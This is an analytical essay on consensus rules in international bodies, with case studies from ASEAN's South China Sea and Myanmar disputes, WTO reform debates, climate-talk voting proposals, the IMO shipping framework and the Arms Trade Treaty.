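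*ASEAN'S Code of Conduct in the South China Sea* (Carlyle Thayer, 2012) quotes at length from a leaked record of the ministers' closed meeting on 9 July. Malaysia's minister called it "totally unacceptable" to leave the subject out, and Singapore's said silence would damage ASEAN. Albert del Rosario of the Philippines recited Martin Niemöller's lines about people who did not speak out when the Nazis came for others. Hor Namhong spoke last and declared that there was no consensus. He said "We are not a tribunal" and argued that ASEAN should not name this shoal because it had never named the other disputed islands.

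Whoever leaked the record presumably wanted Cambodia to take the blame, but one exchange in it helps Cambodia's case by showing that the Philippines and Vietnam also turned down a compromise that day. Malaysia suggested replacing the mention of the shoal with "disputed area", which Indonesia and Hor Namhong said they could accept. But del Rosario did not consider the shoal disputed, and Vietnam's minister, Pham Binh Minh, said the same of his country's economic zone. He added that some countries were trying to turn undisputed waters into disputed ones.

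By the end of the week, the Indonesian and Singaporean ministers had persuaded the countries that wanted the communiqué to mention the South China Sea dispute to accept new wording. Cambodia's foreign minister, Hor Namhong, rejected it and walked out of the last meeting. He said afterwards that he had offered to issue the communiqué without the dispute, according to DW's *Tensions paralyze ASEAN talks*. The ministers issued no communiqué, so they also lost the rest of the text, including passages on human rights and on development gaps between members. Singapore's minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that "silence is not neutral either", according to a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2012).

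Nobody voted, so accounts differ on how isolated Cambodia was. A senior Thai official said that Cambodia had rejected a compromise among the other nine members, according to TODAY's *ASEAN fails to reach consensus* (2012). CSIS's *China Reveals Its Hand on ASEAN in Phnom Penh* mentions reports that two members supported Cambodia, the chair. A Cambodian ambassador claimed that eight members had agreed on everything except paragraph 16, and that the Philippines and Vietnam were holding out.

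Cambodia could have blocked the paragraph as an ordinary member, but as chair, Hor Namhong also announced whether there was consensus and decided whether to publish anything. When members cannot agree, the chair can issue a statement in its own name, as Malaysia did in 2015 when defence ministers from ASEAN and eight other countries could not agree on a joint text. Presidents of climate conferences have sometimes overruled an objector, but in Phnom Penh the chair was the objector. According to Thayer, no minister at the 9 July meeting directly challenged how Hor Namhong ran it.

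Few analysts think that Cambodia acted alone. One diplomat said that "China bought the chair". A journalist reported that Cambodian officials had shown the draft to Chinese officials, who found it unacceptable. Cambodia's ambassador to Thailand called a similar claim slanderous without directly denying it. Most tellingly, a Chinese scholar close to his country's security ministry said "we co-ordinated very well with Cambodia". It is unclear how much pressure China had to apply. Cambodia has no claim of its own in these waters and received a great deal of Chinese aid and investment, so it already had good reason to avoid offending Beijing.

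Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, then flew to five capitals in two days and got all ten governments to accept six principles, including self-restraint, respect for the law of the sea and early completion of a code of conduct with China. Hor Namhong, as chair, published them on 20 July. The principles restored ASEAN's appearance of unity but left out everything Cambodia had objected to, including any mention of Scarborough Shoal or economic zones.

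### Kunming and Vientiane, 2016

Four years later ASEAN did agree on a statement, then withdrew it within hours. Its foreign ministers met their Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Kunming, China, on 14 June 2016. Thayer (2021), in *The South China Sea in Multilateral Forums*, reconstructs what happened, mainly from a report in The Straits Times.

All ten ministers had agreed on a text for Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, to read at a joint press conference with Wang. It said that ASEAN "cannot ignore what is happening in the South China Sea". At the last minute, China presented its own ten-point consensus, which the ministers would not accept. They decided it would be rude for Balakrishnan to contradict Wang in public, so he skipped the press conference and they planned to release their text separately. China then reportedly lobbied Cambodia and Laos, which withdrew their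 support.

Malaysia released the text anyway and retracted it about three hours later, citing "urgent amendments". According to Business Recorder, a Malaysian spokeswoman said that ASEAN's secretariat had approved the release and then reported the retraction. At least four governments issued their own statements.

Malaysia argued that the ministers had already reached consensus, so they did not need to decide whether to issue the statement. A former secretariat official, writing for the Singapore research institute ISEAS (2016), replied that Malaysia knew the consensus had collapsed and should have spoken only for itself. In the climate talks, objections raised after the gavel falls have generally come too late. ASEAN's ministers had agreed on their text without a formal step of this kind, so members could change their minds until it was published, and in this case even afterwards.

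A month later, on 12 July, an international tribunal rejected China's sweeping maritime claims in a case the Philippines had brought under the Law of the Sea Convention. China rejected the ruling. Less than two weeks later, ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Vientiane, Laos. The Philippines wanted the communiqué to mention the ruling, and Cambodia objected. After days of deadlock, the Philippines dropped its request, and China publicly thanked Cambodia, according to *ASEAN breaks deadlock on South China Sea, Beijing thanks Cambodia for support* (Martina and Mogato, 2016).

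*Asean makes no mention of Hague ruling in Vientiane meet* (2016) reports that the communiqué "took note of the concerns expressed by some ministers" about land reclamation, wording that left the other ministers uncommitted. The Los Angeles Times (2016) called the result an "unequivocal diplomatic victory" for China. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs (2016) maintained that the essence of the ruling was in the second paragraph, and Chong (2016), in *Resilience of the ASEAN Way*, defended the text as a reasonable product of ASEAN's diplomatic style. The Philippines avoided a repeat of the Phnom Penh meeting, which had ended without a communiqué, but it gave up an explicit mention of the ruling, the point that mattered most to it.

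A draft from the April 2018 summit, marked with each government's comments, shows how governments remove such wording. Seven points dealt with the South China Sea, and Thayer counts 16 comments on them, including seven from Cambodia. The Philippines and Vietnam asked to welcome the tribunal's ruling. Cambodia wanted to delete even the phrase "full respect for legal and diplomatic processes", which ASEAN uses to allude to the ruling, but five governments wanted to keep it. Malaysia, which has its own claims in the sea, joined Cambodia in asking to cut words from a passage on land reclamation and military building. The leaders cut four of the seven points entirely.

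### The code of conduct

ASEAN has been seeking a code of conduct with China since the 1990s. The Philippines asked for one after China occupied Mischief Reef, which both countries claim, in 1995. When ASEAN and China exchanged drafts in March 2000, they disagreed about which waters the code would cover, construction on reefs and islands, military activity near the Spratly Islands, and the arrest of fishermen. In 2002 they settled for a declaration that was not legally binding, in which they promised to work towards a code "on the basis of consensus".

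ASEAN and China took until 2011 to agree on guidelines for carrying out their 2002 declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. ASEAN's draft said that its members would consult each other before meeting China. China objected because it wanted to deal with each claimant separately, and ASEAN dropped the clause after six years and 21 drafts.

ASEAN's members also had to agree on what to ask China for. In 2012 they cut four of the ten articles in a Philippine draft, including plans for a joint cooperation area. They also cut sensitive phrases about militarisation and intimidation. All ten members could present the remaining text to China, but reaching consensus had weakened ASEAN's opening position before the bargaining began.

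The two sides published a framework in 2017 (Po and Sreng, *Stormy Voyage at Sea*, 2024) and adopted guidelines for speeding up the talks in 2023. The Philippines hoped to finish the code while it chaired ASEAN in 2026. It oversaw nine rounds of negotiations, and the agreed share of the text rose from about 50% to 80%, the figure its foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced on 15 November.

Like the bracket counts in Paris, this count of paragraphs exaggerates the progress. Negotiators have settled only one of the four main issues, how the code relates to the 2002 declaration. *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that the code's legal force and geographical scope are still open. Lazaro said there had not been enough time and another five or six months might be enough. That seems optimistic, since the two sides were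 already arguing about scope in 2000.

Some Filipino analysts were relieved. Aries Arugay told Cepeda that a weak code could restrict the Philippines but do little to restrain China. Dindo Manhit would rather have no code than one that sacrificed Philippine maritime rights, and suspected that "China wants something that ASEAN cannot give".

### How much does the rule explain?

ASEAN's consensus rule explains fairly well why the ministers issued no joint statement in Phnom Penh. The ministers of the Philippines, Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore wanted a passage on recent events, and Brunei's minister said he could support one but would be guided by the chair. Counting Brunei, that was six of the ten members, enough for a simple majority. The rule also made China's task easier, because it had to win over only one government to stop a text, instead of the five it would have needed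 under majority voting.

The consensus rule is a weaker explanation for ASEAN's silence on the tribunal's ruling. Asia Times (2026) reports that on the tenth anniversary, in July 2026, 14 countries reaffirmed that the ruling was binding and the EU issued its own endorsement. The Philippines was the only ASEAN member to sign either statement, although the others could have signed without ASEAN's agreement. Even Vietnam, which had wanted to welcome the ruling in 2018, did not sign. ASEAN might therefore have stayed silent even if it had put the matter to a vote. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that signs alone is more exposed to Chinese retaliation than one that votes with a group.

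A code of conduct for the South China Sea would need China's agreement even if ASEAN abolished its consensus rule. ASEAN also does not always get its way when its members agree. At a 2015 defence meeting, China and Russia opposed any mention of artificial islands. All ten ASEAN members backed the United States in preferring no joint statement to one that avoided the subject, and none was issued. In 2018 ASEAN agreed on a paragraph about the South China Sea for a document of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. The movement left it out, as it had left out a similar passage in 2016 under Chinese pressure.

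China's conduct at sea depends even less on how ASEAN makes decisions. In July 2026, Chinese and Philippine forces clashed at Second Thomas Shoal the day before ASEAN's foreign ministers met in Manila. *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test* (Huynh, Lin and Fong, 2026) reports that a standoff at Scarborough Shoal followed the day after the ministers' meeting with China. A stronger communiqué would probably not have prevented either incident.

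### Keeping Myanmar's leader out

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. ASEAN's leaders met the coup leader, General Min Aung Hlaing, in Jakarta that April and announced a plan called the Five-Point Consensus. CNA's *ASEAN, China reach provisional agreement on 80% of South China Sea code* (2026) lists the points:

1. All parties would stop the violence immediately.
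2. They would begin a dialogue to seek a peaceful solution.
3. A special envoy of the ASEAN chair would mediate.
4. ASEAN would provide humanitarian aid through its disaster-relief centre.
5. The envoy would visit Myanmar and meet everyone concerned.

The plan contained no deadlines or penalties. The army kept attacking its opponents and would not let the envoy meet Aung San Suu Kyi. By October, several governments no longer wanted to attend that month's summit with Min Aung Hlaing. A proposal to exclude him seemed hopeless because Myanmar could object to it.

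In 2021, ASEAN's foreign ministers kept Myanmar's junta leader, Min Aung Hlaing, out of the summit by requiring consensus to invite him rather than to exclude him. Brunei, which held the chair, announced that the ministers had not reached consensus on a political representative from Myanmar, so ASEAN would invite a non-political one. Myanmar objected, and the other members recorded its reservations. It refused to send a non-political representative, so nobody represented it at the summit.

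Suppose nine members want to exclude a general from a meeting and his own government wants him to attend. If the proposal is to exclude him, his government objects and he attends. If the proposal is to invite him, any of the nine can object and he stays at home. The members' views and the consensus rule are the same in both cases, but the outcome when they disagree is different. In reality the other members were divided, which made requiring consensus for an invitation even more useful, since one firm opponent was enough to keep him out.

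Myanmar had a reasonable complaint about its leader's exclusion from the summit. ASEAN's charter says the summit consists of the members' heads of state or government, so they arguably don't need the other members' consensus to attend. The other members could answer that the coup's opponents had formed a rival government, so it was not clear who Myanmar's head of government was. But inviting an official instead was also a decision that called for consensus, and Myanmar had objected to that too. Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* (2026) says that ASEAN had never before shut out a member's political representatives or disregarded its objections in this way.

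The exclusion of Min Aung Hlaing has since proved hard to reverse. Cambodia took over the chair in 2022, and its prime minister, Hun Sen, soon visited the general, but ASEAN's leaders upheld the exclusion at the two summits Cambodia hosted that November. Lazaro said in January 2026 that the decision "can only be changed by consensus". Any one government that wants to keep him out can therefore block a change, just as Cambodia could block agreement in Phnom Penh in 2012.

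Leaders have reviewed the plan at summit after summit. In October 2025, they again found a "lack of substantive progress" and kept Myanmar's representation at summits and foreign ministers' meetings non-political (ASEAN, 2025). Myanmar had also lost its 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines. The leaders decided that the alphabetical rotation would continue from the Philippines, so Myanmar's next turn will be in 2036 unless they change the order.

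Myanmar's military-backed authorities held elections in three phases from December 2025, and then claimed to be a civilian government entitled to full representation. ASEAN's foreign ministers said in January that elections alone could not substitute for an end to violence and an inclusive dialogue, according to Thai PBS World. At their summit in Cebu in May, the leaders welcomed the release of more than 4,000 prisoners and Aung San Suu Kyi's transfer to a "designated residence", but saw only "minimal progress" on ASEAN's peace plan, the Five-Point Consensus, according to ASEAN. By July the ministers were discussing benchmarks for Myanmar, while Myanmar's parliament called the plan interference.

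In November 2026 ASEAN's leaders kept Myanmar's representation non-political but said they might gradually restore full political representation after "sustained and concrete progress", the Daily Tribune reports. Lazaro said the first step would be to end the violence, and that bombings and displacement were continuing. A director-general for ASEAN affairs represented Myanmar at the summit and described what the country had done so far. The other members wanted it to do more before they would let its foreign minister return to formal meetings.

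The exclusion has done little to end the war. It has somewhat reduced the generals' standing, but it has not touched their revenue or weapons, or stopped other members from dealing with them. According to Fulcrum, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore have supported the exclusion most firmly, while others have pursued separate talks. Even Malaysia's foreign minister went to Myanmar's capital in October 2025, while Malaysia was chairing ASEAN. Huynh and colleagues warn that such contacts could gradually make the new administration seem normal when it has done little to earn this.

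### The rule or the members?

| Episode | What needed consensus | Who refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phnom Penh, 2012 | A text alluding to Scarborough Shoal and economic zones | Cambodia | No communiqué |
| Kunming, 2016 | Releasing a statement already agreed | Reportedly Cambodia and Laos | Statement withdrawn |
| Vientiane, 2016 | Mentioning the tribunal's ruling | Cambodia | Communiqué without it |
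| Summit of October 2021 | Inviting Myanmar's leader | Some of the other members | An invitation for an official only |

In each dispute, the side that was content with the result of disagreement got its way. Cambodia could live with silence about the South China Sea, and the governments that opposed Min Aung Hlaing could live with an empty seat. The choice of question therefore matters a great deal, and the chair has a lot of influence over it. The Philippines cannot use Brunei's method against China, because no wording of the question would produce a condemnation of China by default when members disagree about issuing one.

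Myanmar was also easier to pressure than China. Its generals had little to offer governments that supported them and no way to threaten the others, while China is a major trading partner for the whole region. Cambodia, which objected in Phnom Penh, also had China's backing.

Risk analyst Lam Duc Vu argues in Asia Times that the Philippines had every advantage in 2026, including control of the draft, yet produced a foreign ministers' communiqué nearly identical on the South China Sea to Malaysia's the year before. Because no chair has done better, he puts most of the blame on the consensus rule. But the same facts could also be explained by most members not wanting to confront China.

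The legal scholar Robert Beckman (2025) emphasises that members struggle to agree on language because their interests in the maritime disputes are very different. In 2012, Shanmugam blamed a lack of political will, though he thought most countries had agreed. The Asan Forum's *ASEAN's Failing Grade in the South China Sea* cites both ASEAN's internal dynamics and China's growing conviction that its claims are superior. This combination is the most convincing explanation for the difficulty over the code of conduct, which has had to satisfy China as well as every ASEAN government. The consensus rule and Cambodia's use of the chair better explain the missing communiqué of 2012.

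Myanmar's exclusion suggests that ASEAN can relax the consensus rule when enough members want to. Jael Tan argues in Fulcrum that ASEAN should spell out the limits of consensus, including how it applies when a member seriously breaches the charter. The obvious reform would be to deny that member a say in its own case. This would have given the ministers a firmer basis for acting in 2021 than a dispute over invitations. But governments that fear a future crisis at home have reason to resist the reform, and Myanmar could block the required charter amendment by not ratifying it.

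## Would other decision rules work better?

Most reformers want members to seek consensus first and let a large majority decide only if that fails, rather than replace consensus with ordinary majority voting. *Framework for the Future* (Kemp, 2014) examined whether the climate talks could adopt such a rule. It cites a count in which 79% of international institutions practised consensus but only 47% had written it into their rules, so many organisations choose not to vote even though their rules don't require consensus.

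### How a vote would change the bargaining

Kemp argues that a voting rule can produce more agreement than a consensus rule, even if nobody votes. Under consensus, an objector can wait until the others meet its demands. If the others could outvote it, the objector would do better to accept a compromise while they still offer one.

Suppose a text is worth a total of 20 to ten members of an organisation and nothing to the eleventh. If the eleventh can block the text, it can demand concessions worth almost 20, because the other ten would lose the full 20 if it refused. If nine votes out of 11 can pass the text, the eleventh can gain very little by threatening to vote against it.

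But suppose 12 of the 20 depend on the eleventh member taking part, perhaps because it has a large market or high emissions. If the others outvote it and it stays out, they get only 8, so it can still demand up to 12 for its cooperation. A voting rule therefore weakens objectors whose participation the others don't need, such as Bolivia in Cancún, much more than it weakens China or the United States.

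### What governments would give up

The usual argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted. Some of the people Kemp interviewed feared that an outvoted country would ignore the result. Kemp replies that the climate regime could make access to carbon markets or climate finance depend on compliance. That might persuade a country that receives climate finance, but it would give a donor or an oil exporter little reason to comply.

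Consent doesn't guarantee compliance either. Min Aung Hlaing attended the meeting that produced ASEAN's Five-Point Consensus but didn't comply with it, and Canada ratified the Kyoto target it later abandoned. When governments do keep promises made by consensus, it is hard to know whether their consent was the reason, because they tend to accept what they already planned to do.

Naidu records that in May 2024 the WTO's African Group and the ACP Group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states called any change to consensus a non-negotiable red line. They took this position even though developing countries would have the numbers to win many votes, arguing that consensus shields the smallest and poorest members from more powerful ones.

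Their position makes more sense if powerful countries can put pressure on voters. A three-quarters majority of the WTO's 166 members is 125, so 42 members can block a decision by withholding their votes. The 45 African members could therefore block one alone. But if every other member voted yes, a large trading partner would have to win over only four of the 45 to get the decision passed, whereas under consensus it would have to win over all of them.

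Kemp acknowledges that a veto can also stop a text for being too weak. After the Belém conference, the campaign lawyer Erika Lennon called for majority voting in the climate talks "so the global majority can act", Dawn reports. The dispute in Antalya a year later suggests that majority voting might have disappointed her. If all 198 parties had voted under a three-quarters rule, 50 opponents could have defeated the Antalya Pact. At least 32 states opposed it, so it might well have passed without mentioning fossil fuels. The 130 or so countries that wanted explicit wording on fossil fuels would have fallen short of the 149 votes needed to add it. These numbers are a rough guide, because governments would have campaigned differently if they had expected a vote.

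### The three-quarters proposal

Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the climate convention in May 2011, five months after Espinosa overruled Bolivia in Cancún. Their amendment would let a three-quarters majority decide if every effort at consensus failed. They submitted a new version in December (UNFCCC, *Revised proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico*, 2011). Article 18 of the convention already gives each party one vote, and IISD (2011) described the proposal's aim as making this right to vote effective.

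Colombia, Costa Rica and the EU supported the idea of voting, according to Kemp, while Saudi Arabia and Bolivia strongly opposed it. The United States, China and India avoided taking a clear position. Kemp suspects they also opposed it but had no need to say so while Saudi Arabia was blocking it.

Money was still a problem, as it had been in 1995. The G77 has 134 members, just above two thirds of the parties. Under a three-quarters rule, it would need about 15 more votes to pass a decision, but the two dozen or so countries that the convention requires to provide finance could not block one by themselves. At the 2013 conference in Warsaw, Saudi Arabia said finance was the one area where the parties could talk about voting, which is unlikely to have reassured the donors. Kemp suggests requiring larger majorities for financial decisions, or weighting countries' votes by their population, vulnerability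 and commitments to cut emissions.

The rules of procedure still need consensus, so opponents could block a voting rule again, as they did in 1995. The parties could instead amend the convention by a three-quarters vote, but the amendment would bind only those that ratified it. If Saudi Arabia did not ratify, some parties would work under a voting rule and others under consensus, and the conference might have to take each decision twice.

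Kemp sees a loophole that would let a determined president declare the rules of procedure adopted over an objection, as presidents have done with other decisions, and a legal challenge would probably fail. But the Cancún decisions, adopted over Bolivia's objection, lasted because other governments used them and they demanded little of Bolivia. A government that lost a vote under a rule adopted this way could dispute the rule itself, and would have a new reason to do so after every defeat.

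In December 2014 the parties postponed the proposal to the Paris conference, according to the Third World Network. The UNFCCC's *COP30 agenda as adopted* still listed it in 2025, as "held in abeyance". Kemp thought a change would probably take a crisis. That may be right, but the talks have had several crises since Copenhagen and none has been enough.

A single government can also block a change to the WTO's consensus clause or to ASEAN's charter by not ratifying it. EU governments overcame a similar obstacle when they unanimously agreed to more majority voting in the Treaty of Nice, partly because they expected enlargement to make unanimity unworkable. But they already shared a court, a budget and a single market, so a government that lost one vote could expect to gain from others. Even so, EU ministers seldom vote formally.

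### "Responsible consensus" at the WTO

The WTO's treaty already allows voting, but members don't use it, so the current proposals are mostly meant to make objecting harder or less necessary. Naidu's survey of the submissions shows that members are far apart. In January 2026 the EU called for "responsible consensus" and argued that treating consensus as unanimity had caused paralysis. It wanted members to face greater political consequences for blocking decisions, and it wanted to explore "constructive abstention", in which a member declines to support a decision but lets it pass.

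The EU and the United Kingdom also suggested opt-outs, which would let a decision take effect without applying to a member that rejected it. The United Kingdom also proposed silence procedures, under which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline.

The African Group rejects "consensus minus one" and any weighting of votes by market share. It argues that the treaty provides for consensus without adjectives such as "responsible" or "flexible", and that adding them would take away existing rights. But it would consider mediation and referring deadlocks to ministers at home, as long as consensus remained. India calls consensus foundational and argues that any departure from an integrated set of rules for all members would need the consent of the whole membership.

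The African Group has the better reading of the existing rule, though that doesn't settle whether members should keep it. The EU is right that consensus is not unanimity, but under Article IX a formal objection blocks a decision even if the reasons for it are irresponsible.

Opt-outs look more promising where a decision can work without the objector. In Yaoundé, Brazil and Türkiye could have kept the right to charge duties on downloads while the other members renewed the moratorium, which would have addressed Brazil's stated concern about its freedom to regulate. But if Brazil was really blocking the text because of agriculture, as diplomats told AFP, it would have had no reason to accept an opt-out on e-commerce.

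Members have made little progress on any of this. By December 2025, Petter Ølberg had concluded that the ideas on decision-making were too varied for ministers to settle the following March, according to a Reuters report (Country Guide, *WTO chair rules out reform deal at next major meeting, document shows*). Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, wrote in June 2026 that he had heard many complaints in Yaoundé about how consensus works but no arguments for abandoning it (*After MC14*).

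The Japanese ambassador Katsuro Nagai took over the talks on decision-making that month. Nagai's August report, which Kanth (2026) describes in *WTO*, listed voting, opt-outs and a larger role for chairs among the possibilities. Members had also asked how they would apply a test of "material harm", under which a government could presumably block a decision only if it would suffer real damage. Nobody had settled who would judge the damage. A trade envoy complained to the Third World Network that members had never collectively agreed to start these talks.

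By late October members were aiming for some kind of result at the 2028 ministerial conference. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) notes that the facilitators based their claims of progress mainly on the number of papers and meetings. Members are attached to the consensus rule because they fear that a vote could impose new obligations on them, according to an explanation published by Financial Express.

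### A vote nobody has needed

Supporters of voting often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can "adjust" the phase-out schedule for a chemical already covered by the treaty. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it.

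The parties have tightened the schedules several times and have never had to vote. Kemp believes the possibility of a vote encouraged reluctant governments to compromise. That is plausible, but there would also have been no votes if nobody had cared enough to force one. Money may have done more than the threat of a vote. Richer countries paid developing countries' extra costs through a special fund, and when the parties sped up the phase-out of one group of chemicals in 2007, they also promised stable and sufficient funding. Manufacturers had also found substitutes for many of the chemicals.

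### A vote that postponed a climate measure

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has a voting rule much like the one reformers want for the climate talks. Its members have recently voted in a serious climate dispute over the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases ships emit per unit of energy and charge ships that exceed the limits. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships.

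Formal adoption that October would have required a two-thirds majority of the eligible governments present and voting. Before they could vote, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, a motion that needed only a simple majority. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. It would have failed if four of the countries that supported it had voted against it.

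Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some countries that had approved the framework in April voted for the delay. China supported the delay too, according to Lloyd's List, although it had openly favoured the framework before the meeting. Greece and Cyprus broke with the rest of the EU and abstained. The Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against the framework's supporters, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The threats probably changed some votes, but the number is unknown.

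Even a successful vote might not have brought the framework into force. IMO amendments normally take effect by "tacit acceptance", under which governments accept them unless they object by a deadline. According to an IMO resolution on an earlier amendment to the same rules, objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, are enough to stop an amendment. The Maritime Executive's *IMO fails to adopt and adjourns for one year* suggests that the framework's supporters risked winning the vote without enough authority to survive such objections. Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, was among the opponents. The United States and Saudi Arabia also wanted to require governments to accept the framework explicitly, in which case a government that did nothing would have helped to block it.

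The year's delay did not produce agreement. At the committee's next session, in spring 2026, nearly 100 delegations spoke, and the committee promised to rebuild consensus, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). The United States wanted the IMO to drop the framework altogether. A group of mainly oil-producing countries, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, insisted on consensus for any measure, although the IMO's rules did not require it.

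The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that in September, observers thought at least two thirds of states supported a central system for charging ships and rewarding early adopters. If they were right, supporters may have had enough votes to adopt something. But another working group ended in November without an agreed text, and some delegations now argued that mandatory payments did not belong in this part of the shipping treaty.

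The committee was supposed to resume the adjourned session on 4 December, when it could have voted on adoption, but it decided to spend the day on ordinary negotiations instead (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). By 3 December governments were poised to reopen the agreed fuel targets, continue talking in 2027 and delay the start of the rules from 2027 to 2029, though this still depended on the next day's closing session (Schuler, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026).

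This result weakens the case that a voting rule would rescue the climate talks. Opponents needed a majority to postpone the framework, whereas one objection might have been enough at a COP, but they found that majority. The framework's supporters were then reluctant to force a vote against the United States and major shipping interests. The result also supports the African Group's fear that a powerful country can win votes through pressure.

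### The Arms Trade Treaty

Voting made a much clearer difference to the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires governments to assess whether weapons they export could be used for atrocities. The United States had made consensus a condition of its support for negotiations. A first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time. On 28 March 2013, at the end of a second conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected to the final text.

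Mexico suggested that the conference could go ahead anyway because the UN had no fixed definition of consensus. Russia protested, and the president, the Australian diplomat Peter Woolcott, did not overrule the three objectors. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where any member can ask for a vote. The Assembly passed it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty took effect in December 2014 for the countries that had ratified it.

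The three objectors delayed the treaty by five days. But the negotiators had written the text under the consensus rule, so it already contained the concessions that the United States and other large exporters had demanded. If governments had expected a vote from the start, the text might have been stricter, but it might also have attracted fewer exporters. Even the softened version has limited reach, because Russia never joined and the United States signed but did not ratify. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a government that doesn't support a treaty at first may still accept it later.

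### Making agreement necessary to stop a decision

Governments can also require consensus to block a decision instead of to adopt one. Under the old GATT, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. When members created the WTO, they agreed that a ruling would take effect unless there was a consensus to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. The winner would have to join that consensus, so in practice adoption became automatic. The same rule applied to requests to set up a dispute panel or to retaliate against a member that ignored a ruling.

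Reverse consensus makes a proposal very hard to block. If each of the 166 members independently has a 99% chance of agreeing to reject a ruling, there is an 81% chance that at least one will refuse and the ruling will be adopted. Under the GATT's rule, which required consensus to adopt a ruling, the same odds would have favored a member trying to block it.

But appointing judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel rulings, required ordinary consensus rather than reverse consensus. The body had seven seats and needed three judges for each case. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their authority, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below three.

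A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending. Losing governments have regained much of the veto that reverse consensus took from them. About 130 members have repeatedly asked to start filling the seats. Some trade lawyers argued for appointing judges by vote, but the dispute rules require consensus for appointments, and members have not tried a vote. Naidu reports that the United States, in its latest reform paper, made no commitment to restoring the Appellate Body and repeated its claim that the judges had wrongly limited countries' responses to unfair competition.

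Governments used a milder version of this idea in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 votes) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision.

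Under this procedure, an accused government needs 31 others to stop an inspection, and it has no say in its own case. Myanmar faces no such disadvantage under ASEAN's charter. But the procedure depends on a government being willing to request a challenge inspection, and no member did in the convention's first quarter-century. Governments may have worried about accusing someone wrongly or inviting an inspection of their own sites.

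### What the comparisons can show

States choose decision rules to suit the subject, so comparing success rates across rules is misleading. They may allow voting where they expect few serious conflicts and insist on consensus where they fear being outvoted. A body that votes could then look more successful because it handles easier subjects. The most useful comparisons are between cases that have different decision rules but are otherwise as similar as possible.

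| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, March and April 2013 | The text and most of the governments | From consensus to a vote | Blocked, then adopted |
| Shipping framework, April and October 2025 | The measure and the organisation | American pressure and the motion before the committee | Approved, then postponed |
| Trade rulings before and after 1995 | The kind of dispute | From consensus to adopt to consensus to reject | The loser could block a ruling, then could not |
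| Montreal Protocol adjustments | The two-thirds rule | The chemicals and the available funding | No votes |

The Arms Trade Treaty is the best evidence that a voting rule can overcome a few objectors, because the same text failed under consensus and passed by vote within a week. It offers little evidence about whether voting makes large powers comply. The IMO case shows that support can collapse even when the formal rule stays the same. Trade rulings are good evidence for reverse consensus, although governments also rewrote many of the trade rules when they adopted it in 1995.

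Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten controls on a chemical already in the treaty, but to add a new one they need an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. They had to use this slower procedure in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. WTO members accepted automatic rulings on obligations they had already taken on, and chemical inspections check whether governments are keeping an existing promise. In each case, governments had accepted the main commitment before they gave up the power to block its enforcement or adjustment. Reformers who want a vote on new obligations in the WTO or the climate talks are asking governments for a considerably larger concession, because they would give up the power to block commitments they have not yet accepted.

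## How do states go ahead without those who object?

Governments that cannot persuade an objector can make an agreement among themselves and let others join later. WTO members call this a plurilateral agreement. It appeals to many reformers because it keeps the consensus rule. But some plurilateral agreements need every member's consent to become part of the WTO's rules, and others achieve little if the objector stays out.

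### Open and closed agreements in the WTO

The easiest way to go ahead is for each participant to change its own commitments. Every WTO member has a schedule, which lists the highest tariffs it may charge and the services markets it has promised to open. In the Information Technology Agreement of December 1996, 29 governments promised to abolish their tariffs on computers, chips, telephones and similar goods, and each wrote the zero tariffs into its own schedule. The most-favoured-nation rule extended these tariffs even to members that had made no such promise.

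This invites free-riding, or enjoying the benefits of a deal without contributing to it. To limit it, the participants agreed that the deal would take effect only if they accounted for about 90% of world trade in these goods. The first 29 accounted for about 83%, and enough others joined by the spring of 1997 to reach 90%. At that level, only about 10% of what a typical participant spends on such imports goes to countries that gave nothing in return. When about 50 members added 201 more products in 2015, India stayed out, but its exporters still got the zero tariffs.

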